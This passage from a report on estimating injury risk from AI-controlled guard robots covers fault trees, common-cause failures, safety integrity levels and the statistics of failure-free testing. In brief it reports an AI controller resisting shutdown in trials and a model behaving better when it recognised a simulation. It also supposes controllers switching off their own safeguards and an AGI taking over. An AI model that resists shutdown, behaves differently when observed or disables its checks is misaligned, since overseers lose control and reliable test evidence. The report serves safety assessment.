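NASA was slow to adopt such calculations. Early in the Apollo programme, an estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged the agency from calculating risks until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other methods that did not use probabilities. The nuclear industry took up risk calculations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely,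 Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explained the method for the US nuclear regulator.

Suppose that the guard robot has two safeguards. A force limiter cuts the motors when a leg pushes too hard against something, and an emergency stop cuts the power when a person presses a button. A tree for the robot injuring someone could look like this:

- The robot strikes someone with harmful force (AND)
  - A dangerous command reaches the motors, once per 1,000 hours (OR)
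    - A sensor gives a wrong reading
    - The program contains an error
    - An outsider sends the command
    - The AI controller selects it
  - The force limiter fails, 1 time in 100
  - The emergency stop fails, 1 time in 100

The four causes below the OR gate correspond to the four explanations for the robot that walked out of the gate. Their rates add up to one dangerous command per 1,000 hours. For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies:

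1/1,000 per hour × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

One of the three inputs is a rate, and the other two are probabilities that a safeguard fails when the command arrives. The result is therefore a rate of one injury per 10 million hours.

The analyst must not count on luck, a principle that Stamatelatos and colleagues call the "No Miracles" rule. If a dangerous command would normally move the leg, the analyst must assume that the leg moves, even though its motor could fail at that moment.

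If a manufacturer has 10,000 of these robots and each works 5,000 hours a year, they work a total of 50 million hours a year. At one injury per 10 million hours, the manufacturer should expect five injuries a year.

### When one cause disables both safeguards

Multiplying the two safeguards' probabilities of failure is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. But they may share a power supply or a circuit board, or a technician may wire both wrongly. They may also share a design error, which the UK's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) compares to a student taking two identical calculators into an exam.

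The usual way to include shared causes is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a part's failures that have a common cause. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 and β is 5%, the chance that both fail is

β × q + ((1 − β) × q)² = 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059

The first term is the chance that one cause disables both safeguards, and the second is the chance that they fail separately. Multiplying their sum by one dangerous command per 1,000 hours gives about 5.9 injuries per 10 million hours. For the fleet of 10,000 robots, the expected number of injuries rises from five a year to about 30, even though 95% of each safeguard's failures are still independent.

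An injury rate that low is very hard for any one operator to notice. A firm with a single robot would wait about 340 years on average for its first injury, while the manufacturer would receive a report about every 12 days.

Shared causes also limit the benefit of extra safeguards. If the manufacturer adds a third safeguard that fails 1 time in 100, a calculation that assumes independence gives one injury per billion hours, a hundredfold improvement. If the same common cause also disables the third safeguard, the injury rate falls only from 5.9 to 5.0 per 10 million hours. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a similar example with three parts, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000. If just 1% of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all three, losing all three is 10,000 times as likely as it would be if the parts failed independently.

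A beta factor of 5% may be optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an earlier handbook had used 5% to 7%. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment, while others had far more than expected. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation behind the study, updated the factors again in the 2021 edition of its *PDS Data Handbook*.

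These values come from groups of similar equipment, such as many valves on one platform. A force limiter and an emergency stop are less alike, so they should share fewer causes of failure, provided their designers keep them separate. If both depend on the same computer, a beta factor taken from valves could be too low.

### What a safety integrity level covers

Engineers often rate safeguards by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 in the international standard IEC 61508. A higher level means a lower chance of dangerous failure. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs explains that the limits depend on how often the safeguard has to act:

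| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

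Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains how engineers can calculate the highest acceptable chance of failure for a rarely needed safeguard from the rate of harm they will tolerate and how often the safeguard must act. If people would tolerate one injury in 1,000 years and the safeguard has to act every two years, it can fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires SIL 2.

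The fault tree's results of 1 and 5.9 injuries per 10 million hours both fall within the hourly range for SIL 2, the first at the border with SIL 3. This does not make the guard robot a SIL 2 machine, because a level applies to a safety function, such as cutting the power when someone presses the button, while the tree's results also depend on how rarely dangerous commands occur.

The safeguards themselves do worse. A dangerous command arrives about five times in a working year, so the SIL limits on failures per hour apply. If each safeguard, like the relay, has a hidden failure once per 50,000 hours, neither reaches SIL 1, which requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. Together they would reach SIL 1 at best, because if 5% of failures have a common cause, those alone would disable both safeguards once per million hours.

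A safety function can also have a lower level than any of its parts. Schneider Electric notes that engineers must add the hourly rates of dangerous failure for all the parts in the chain. If a button, a relay and a motor switch each fail dangerously 4 times per 10 million hours, each part is within the range for SIL 2, but the whole chain fails dangerously 12 times per 10 million hours, which is only SIL 1.

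ABB lists two conditions that a safety function must meet to reach a given SIL, besides a low enough failure rate. The first concerns its architecture, meaning how many faults it can tolerate and what share of its failures are safe. In the machinery standard described in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, for example, a part without a backup can reach no more than SIL 1 if 60% to 90% of its failures are safe, but a backup that lets the function survive one fault raises the limit to SIL 2. The second condition, systematic capability, concerns how the devices and the safety function were designed. It is meant to limit design errors, which the failure rate does not include, since Pilz specifies that the hourly limits cover dangerous random hardware failures.

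A high level for the stop circuit therefore does not make the AI controller's commands safer. It does not limit how often the robot leaves its post either, because a false stop normally counts as a safe failure. A force limiter with the wrong setting could meet its level and still let the robot break someone's arm.

### Which input changes the answer most

To find out which numbers matter, engineers change one input at a time and recalculate. The table starts from the tree with a common-cause share of 5%:

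| Change | Injuries per 10 million hours | Injuries a year among 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 30 |
| Halve the rate of dangerous commands | 3.0 | 15 |
| Halve both safeguards' chance of failing | 2.7 | 14 |
| Halve the common-cause share, to 2.5% | 3.5 | 17 |
| Halve only the force limiter's independent failures | 5.5 | 27 |
| Raise the common-cause share to 20% | 21 | 103 |
| Someone presses the emergency stop too late 1 time in 10 | 15 | 77 |
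| Someone disconnects the force limiter | 100 | 500 |

Improving one safeguard alone prevents few injuries, because about 85% of the injuries in the original tree involve a shared cause. A manufacturer that wants to improve the safeguards should first separate their power supplies, circuits and maintenance. Disconnecting the force limiter, however, makes injuries 17 times as common. A part can contribute little to the current risk and still be essential, so Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend calculating both how much it contributes now and how much the risk would change without it.

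The emergency stop also depends on someone pressing the button in time. The original tree assumes the stop fails only 1 time in 100, which leaves almost no room for human delay. A robot's leg can hit someone before anyone reacts, so even assuming the person is late 1 time in 10 is probably optimistic. Where nobody can react in time, the analyst should leave the emergency stop out of the tree. With only the force limiter left, the estimate would be 100 injuries per 10 million hours.

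Some inputs are also much less certain than others. NASA's data for the Space Shuttle included a leak rate for a burst disc, a seal that breaks when the pressure gets too high. The handbook's table lists no failures and no hours of exposure for it, so the rate cannot have come from counting leaks from that disc. The rate's uncertainty range runs from about one leak in 2.3 million hours to one in 10,000. Analysts can carry such ranges through the tree by drawing a random value for each input, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times.

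For a robot steered by an AI model, the least certain input is likely to be the rate of dangerous commands, and proving that they are rare would take a great deal of testing. The injury rate rises in proportion to this input. If dangerous commands came once per 10 hours instead of once per 1,000, the fleet's 30 injuries a year would become almost 3,000. The rate of dangerous commands could change the answer more than any other number in the tree, including the common-cause share, which has the largest effect among the safeguards.

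The source of a dangerous command may also affect the safeguards. An intruder who takes control of the robot, or an AI controller with access to the safeguards' software, might switch them off first. If this happened with 1 dangerous command in 100, it would add 100 injuries per 10 million hours, about 17 times as many as the original tree predicts. A force limiter that neither could change would prevent most of these injuries.

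## How much testing would show that such a failure is rare?

The guard robot's fault tree depends on how often dangerous commands reach the motors, and nobody has a record of that for a new AI controller. Running robots and counting failures works well when failures are common, but a failure that happens once in 10 million hours may not appear in any test a manufacturer can afford. Engineers then have to work out what they can conclude from a test with no failures.

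### A test without failures

Suppose a fleet runs for T hours in total without injuring anyone. If the injury rate is λ, the chance of this result is exp(−λT), by the same formula as for finishing a shift. A high rate would make the result unlikely. Engineers commonly rule out every rate that would have given it a chance below 5%, so the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

exp(−λT) = 0.05

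λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 20 is 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about three divided by the number of failure-free hours.

To show that a robot injures people less than once per 10 million hours, as in the simplest version of the fault tree, a manufacturer needs 30 million hours without an injury. One robot running day and night would take about 3,400 years. A fleet of 10,000 would take 125 days if the robots ran day and night, and about seven months if each worked 5,000 hours a year.

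According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the robot was to be safe before the test.

Many good robots would also fail the test. A robot that averages exactly one injury per 10 million hours would average three in 30 million hours, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. A robot ten times safer would still fail about one time in four.

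Testing the branches of the fault tree separately is much faster. Engineers need 3,000 hours without a dangerous command to show that such commands come less than once per 1,000 hours, and about 300 successful trials to show that a safeguard fails less than 1 time in 100. But separate tests would not reveal common-cause failures. Engineers would have to trigger both safeguards at once about 5,000 times without a joint failure to show directly that joint failures are no more frequent than the rate calculated from the fault tree with a 5% common-cause share.

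### What one failure changes

If one injury occurs during the test, engineers look for the rate at which the chance of having at most one injury is 5%:

exp(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05

The solution is λT ≈ 4.7, so the upper limit rises from 3/T to 4.7/T. The manufacturer now needs 47 million hours to support the same claim, or about 200 days with 10,000 robots.

A manufacturer should decide the length of the test beforehand. Suppose it instead plans to stop at 30 million hours if nobody has been injured, and to continue to 47 million if one person has. A robot that narrowly misses the target then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%.

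### Counts from a handful of trials

When the behaviour is common, engineers can estimate both a lower and an upper limit for its probability. In Palisade Research's experiment, the AI controller of a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The lower end of a 95% interval is the probability at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the probability at which the observed count or a lower one would occur equally often.

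| Trials | Resisted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Simulation | 52 of 100 | 42% to 62% |

Both intervals describe a scene that the researchers built to provoke resistance, with a labelled button in view and an unfinished patrol, so neither is a rate for robots in use. They allow for chance variation between repeats of that scene, but not for the difference between it and an ordinary night in a warehouse yard. If the researchers had run 10,000 simulated trials and found the same proportion, the interval would shrink to about 51% to 53% but would still describe only that scene. It also gives a chance per button press and doesn't measure how often people press the button.

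A model can pass every trial in a small test and still fail often. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 orders to stab a baby doll, but a model that obeyed such orders 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of refusing 20 in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown in all 1,000 runs of a maths test with clarified instructions, so by the same 5% standard its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. Even if real stop orders resembled those in the test, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each received five a year could ignore up to 150 a year at that rate.

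### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion 10-hour flights. That is one failure per 10 billion hours, a thousand times stricter than the guard robot's target. One copy of a system that just met this standard would run an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten copies.

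Testers usually correct a program each time it fails, so its failure rate should fall during the test. Engineers have tried to save time by extrapolating this improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one correction to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years.

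Testers tend to first find the errors that cause frequent failures, so later errors take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

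According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, the strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. This supports giving a robot a mechanical force limit that works even when its AI controller is wrong.

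The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

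Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. If the benchmark is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the robots' rate is no higher. An operator can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its robots often injure people, but learning whether they kill people takes much longer.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to show that a car is safe before allowing its mass use, not how to check a fleet already on the road. The 125-day test for guard robots has the same weakness as Jones's calculation,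 because a manufacturer with 10,000 robots to test has probably already put them to work among people. If their injury rate is ten times the target, about 30 people will be injured during the test.

### What earlier evidence can add

Manufacturers usually know something about a robot before testing it. They may have analysed its design, tested its parts and sold similar machines. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the test results. An engineer first chooses a probability distribution, called the prior, to describe how likely different failure rates seem before the test, and then updates that distribution with the results.

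Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two numbers, a and b, which has roughly the same effect as having already seen a failures in b hours. After x more failures in T hours, the expected failure rate is

(a + x) / (b + T)

One prior used to represent an engineer who starts with no knowledge gives the chance of surviving another t hours, after T hours without a failure, as T/(T + t). Under this prior, a robot that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour, the same as the limit calculated without Bayesian methods.

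Prior knowledge can shorten the test. If an engineer's prior knowledge is equivalent to 20 million failure-free hours, only 10 million more are needed to reach the 30 million. But two-thirds of the evidence then comes from that prior knowledge, so the engineer has to justify giving it that much weight.

A manufacturer's record is one possible justification. If its last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A newly trained AI controller could differ greatly from its predecessor even if the same team used the same methods.

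Choosing a whole distribution can also introduce assumptions that nobody intended. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineer states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the robot meets its design goal. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, the lowest justifiable confidence in the claim is

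θ exp(−εT) / [θ exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) exp(−pT)]

Here θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal, ε, and p is the looser limit the engineer wants to claim. In this worst case, a good robot has a failure rate of ε and a bad one has a rate just above p, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Suppose the goal is one injury per 100 million hours and the claim is fewer than one per 10 million. To reach 95% confidence, the engineer would need:

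| Confidence before the test | Hours needed without an injury |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |

The benefit is large only for an engineer who was already confident. Strigini makes the same point about cars, that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify before it.

One injury can undo much of this benefit. An extremely safe robot would almost never cause one, so an injury is evidence that the robot is not that safe. Suppose the engineer with 90% confidence also assumes that no robot can do better than one injury per 10 billion hours, because parts always break eventually. The injury then increases the required testing from 8.3 million hours to about 77 million. If the engineer assumes no such limit, no amount of further testing would restore 95% confidence.

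Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar effect for a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence and reaches 95% after a long run without failures. Then the monitor fails once. If the assessor knows the type of failure but has set a minimum only for the total failure probability, no later run of successes is long enough. If the assessor has set a minimum for each type, a finite run is enough.

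An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred also needs a finite run of tests. Leaving out detail can therefore make software look safer than the full record justifies. A robot manufacturer should record whether each monitor failure was a needless stop or a failure to stop the robot near a person, because a total count doesn't distinguish the two.

These calculations usually assume that failures on different occasions are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

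### Accelerated and simulated tests

Some parts are used so rarely that testers can fit many years of use into a day. To show that an emergency stop fails less than once in 1,000 presses, they need 3,000 successful presses. At five presses a year this would take 600 years, but a machine that presses the button every ten seconds would finish in a little over eight hours. This test would not reproduce the months of damp and disuse between real presses, so testers would also have to try buttons that have stood idle.

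Butler and Finelli calculated how much time testers could save by giving software its inputs faster than they would arrive in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that a program meets their aircraft requirement would take over a million years if it receives ten inputs per second in use, but only 16 days if it receives one per month. A walking robot's controller is much closer to the first case. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually need more time to process each input, and that someone has to check whether each answer was correct.

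Engineers can speed up hardware tests by raising the temperature, load or vibration so that parts age faster, then using a model of ageing to estimate how the parts would perform under normal conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that software has no clear equivalent of this stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events. Heating the guard robot might wear out its seals sooner, but it would not make the AI controller receive conflicting instructions more often.

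Testers can produce such conflicts deliberately. Suppose the order to stay conflicts with another instruction once per 1,000 hours of normal work, and a test creates one conflict a minute. If the robot faces 3,000 conflicts in 50 hours and never deserts, the upper limit on its chance of deserting is 1 in 1,000 per conflict, or one desertion per million hours of work. Waiting for that many conflicts to arise naturally would take 3 million hours. But the result depends on knowing how often conflicts occur in real work and on making the test conflicts resemble real ones.

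A simulator can produce rare situations without putting anyone at risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulators as one alternative to road testing, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. By 2020, the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion, Zhao and colleagues report. The simulated distance is about 36 times the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it supports a safety claim only as far as people can trust the simulator. If the simulated floor is never slippery, more runs will not reveal the danger of slipping.

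An AI model controlling a robot may behave better when it recognizes that it is in a simulation, as GPT-5.6 did with the armed delivery robot. A long simulated record without violence may therefore be weak evidence that violence would be rare in real use.

### When a software update resets the clock

The limit of 3/T applies to a robot that stays the same throughout the test. When a manufacturer changes the software, the hours already accumulated are evidence about the old version. Even a correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction could make the program. They cite evidence that in some large systems, further corrections eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

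Frequent updates can make it impossible to show that a failure is rare enough. If the manufacturer of 10,000 robots updates them every month, each version accumulates only about 7.3 million hours, even if every robot runs continuously. If no injuries occur in that time, the data support an upper limit of about four injuries per 10 million hours, which is four times the target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a manufacturer may also have to release an update in stages, which can leave several versions in use at once. Each version then accumulates hours more slowly. If the AI model runs in the cloud, its supplier could also change it without changing anything on the robots.

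Discarding all the old hours may be too strict. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence from one season counts in another. They assumed 90% confidence that an unchanged driverless car was at least as safe in spring and summer as in autumn and winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from the colder months could replace only about 120 from the warmer ones.

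They leave software updates to future work. To apply the method to a new AI model, a manufacturer would have to justify a similar belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. A higher version number does not justify that belief, as the shutdown tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4 showed.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant when the AI model changes, if a simple safety subsystem keeps that rate low. A robot manufacturer could therefore keep some of its earlier evidence by leaving the force limiter and emergency stop unchanged on separate hardware. The tests of those safeguards would still count, but the new model might send dangerous commands more often, or send commands that the safeguards have never had to stop.

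## Why might the calculated chance be wrong?

The calculated chance can be far off even if engineers make no arithmetic mistakes in the fault tree and test the robot for millions of hours. They multiply the safeguards' chances of failure on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, and they apply test results to next year's work on the assumption that it will resemble the test. When they use a failure rate, they also assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure, and they can count failures only if someone can say what the robot should have done. Any of these assumptions can be wrong for a robot controlled by an AI model, and the robot then usually looks safer than it is.

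### Identical weapons with the same flaw

Gunners use the term "runaway gun" for a machine gun that keeps firing after they release the trigger. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a similar worst case for weapons that select their own targets. If such a weapon starts to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, it may keep attacking them, possibly over a wide area, until it runs out of ammunition.

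Scharre separates the chance of a failure from what he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon can do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the weapon's armament, speed, range and ammunition supply, and on how long people take to stop it. He compares two weapons that home in on radar transmitters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator must launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, and its operator needs only a rough idea of where enemy radars might be. If the same fault made both weapons attack friendly radars, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles could do more damage, because a Harpy destroys itself on its first target.

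A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon. Suppose an army has 1,000 of them, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning on its own side on a given day. If they fail independently, one weapon will go wrong about every ten days, and the army can investigate each case. If they all fail together, all 1,000 will attack their own side on about one day in 10,000. The average number of failures is the same, so the failure rate per weapon doesn't show whether the army faces a series of accidents or a single failure large enough to lose a battle. Scharre calls simultaneous failure mass fratricide and wants armies to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type.

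He argues that people are less prone to this because they differ. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. This is only partly true, because armies also train their soldiers alike. The Patriot crews, for example, shared a habit of trusting the computer. Even so, a soldier who hears an order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as an enemy trick.

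Autonomous weapons generally did not exist when Scharre wrote, so mass fratricide was hypothetical. The premise that identical machines share flaws has better support. The Unitree robots that relied on the same published keys shared a weakness, and they were already on sale.

### Can a good organisation prevent such accidents?

Scharre bases much of his argument on normal accident theory, one of the two theories that Ding compared with his own. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

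At Three Mile Island, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Another valve then opened to release pressure, as designed, but failed to close, and its indicator light also failed. According to Scharre, all this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

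An analyst could have put a stuck valve or a leaking seal into a fault tree beforehand, but few would have thought of a repair tag as part of the cooling system. The calculated chance covers only the combinations somebody thought of, and Scharre concludes that designers often can't predict how frequent such accidents will be.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, developed the rival theory of high-reliability organisations by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These organisations treated small errors as warnings and had several people check the same thing. In an emergency, they let the people closest to the problem make decisions, whatever their rank.

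The two schools disagree most about backups. The Berkeley researchers thought a second person or device catches what the first one misses. Perrow thought every backup also adds parts and connections, which can fail in new ways or hide other failures. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls and thought they fitted normal accident theory better. But none ended in an accidental nuclear explosion, so the Berkeley researchers could cite the same history as evidence for their theory.

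Normal accident theory is of limited use for estimating a chance, because calling accidents inevitable doesn't tell an operator how soon to expect one. Any failure with a constant chance above zero will happen eventually, even one that a good robot causes once in 10 million hours. Scharre's figures for software errors have the same limitation. Programs typically contain 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. At the lowest rate, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would still contain about 2,000 errors. Hidden faults are therefore almost certain, but most may never hurt anyone.

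The Berkeley findings also matter for the guard robot's fault tree, which gave the emergency-stop relay a 1-in-100 chance of being out of order because the firm tested it every 1,000 hours. If the firm lets tests lapse for a year, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. A careful organisation can prevent such a lapse, but it can't do much about a weapon that fires before anyone notices a problem, because the methods the Berkeley researchers admired depend on people having time to act.

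### When the work differs from the test

Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but the tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

A small share of unfamiliar conditions can dominate the total failure rate. If a robot spends a fraction u of its time in conditions that its tests did not cover, its overall rate is

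λ = (1 − u) × λ(familiar) + u × λ(unfamiliar)

Suppose the guard robot injures someone once per 10 million hours in familiar conditions, but once per 1,000 hours in unfamiliar ones. If one working hour in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the unfamiliar hours add ten injuries per 10 million working hours. The true rate is then about 11 times the rate found by testing in familiar conditions, even if the test was long enough and free of mistakes.

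The operator could try to measure u by having the robot record when it has low confidence in what it identifies, but this may not work. In a study Scharre describes, neural networks that usually recognised objects about as well as people identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A robot with such a network could enter an unfamiliar situation and report that everything was normal.

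In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but only 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. He accepts that developers may be able to make language models very reliable at a specific task in a specific setting. But he doesn't consider the models robust, because people still find prompts that get around their safety training despite years of attempts to prevent it.

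### How to state the risk of an attack

Attacks have no natural rate, because people decide when to make them. A relay that welds shut once per 50,000 hours will probably do so about as often next year. A burglar may ignore a fleet of robots for five years, then attack because the warehouse starts storing something valuable. Attackers also look for the conditions in which a machine fails. Someone who discovers a combination of inputs that would occur by chance once in a century can produce it every night.

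An attacker may be able to exploit a machine's predictable reactions without breaking into its software, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. If the guard robot always investigates a noise, a burglar can lure it to the far corner of the yard by throwing stones. Scharre's own example is the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in a few minutes. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, although independent research suggested several causes.

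The guard robot's fault tree included an outsider's commands in its hourly rate of dangerous commands. It is better to take them out and estimate them separately. An analyst can ask how likely an attack is to succeed if someone attempts it, call that chance s, and then assume a number of attempts, n. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Security testers can provide evidence about s by attacking the robot themselves. If they make 300 separate attempts and all of them fail, the same rule that engineers use for failure-free tests puts s below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. The result applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and access. No test can provide n, so the analyst should declare it openly as an assumption:

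| Assumed number of attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, if s is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

A security firm that expects more attackers than the analyst did can then use a different row.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may be wrong. The 1 in 100 could mean that the design has a 1% chance of containing a hole that any competent attacker would find. Then 100 attempts together would have only a 1% chance of success, but if one succeeded, so would all the others. Attackers also learn from their failures, and an easy success attracts imitators, so s and n can rise together. The analyst also needs to state what a successful attack would gain, such as control of one robot or the whole fleet. The count should leave out staged cases, including Erbai if the owner of the larger robots had agreed to the test.

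### Can anyone specify what the robot should do?

Byrnes doubts that the methods behind very reliable machines can currently work for advanced AI. He does not call himself an expert on high-reliability engineering, but he saw colleagues practise it while he was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. Some built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles, and others built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

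The engineers first establish what the device has to do and what heat, vibration and loads it will meet. They then develop a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce many measurements rather than just a pass or fail, because any mismatch with the model may reveal something it leaves out. This helps them predict how the device will perform where they can't test it. The solar sensor worked the first time, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

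Byrnes argues that nobody understands AI this well. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual work that people do. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must take a reading and how much noise is acceptable, but nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable largely because it did things its owners could not have described beforehand.

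Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes identifies as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, took the opposite view in posts from 2021 and 2022. He thought it very foolish for people worried about AI catastrophe to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. He wanted developers to write specifications, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

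Byrnes objects that the length of such a document would make no difference, because a clever AI that obeys only the letter of its rules will find loopholes in any list, and one that obeys their spirit would need only "Don't do bad things." The point about loopholes is convincing for a very capable AI. The second point is weaker, because even a well-meaning AI controller may not know what its operators consider bad. A written rule could specify that the guard robot may block a burglar's way but must let an ambulance crew through, and testers could check whether the robot follows it.

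Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than Achiam's remark suggests. Byrnes thinks that an AGI that could irreversibly take over would have to work the first time, like the solar sensor, so he regards high-reliability practices as the bare minimum. He suspects that the AGI's specification would have to describe its motives instead of its actions, and he admits that he doesn't know how to write such a specification.

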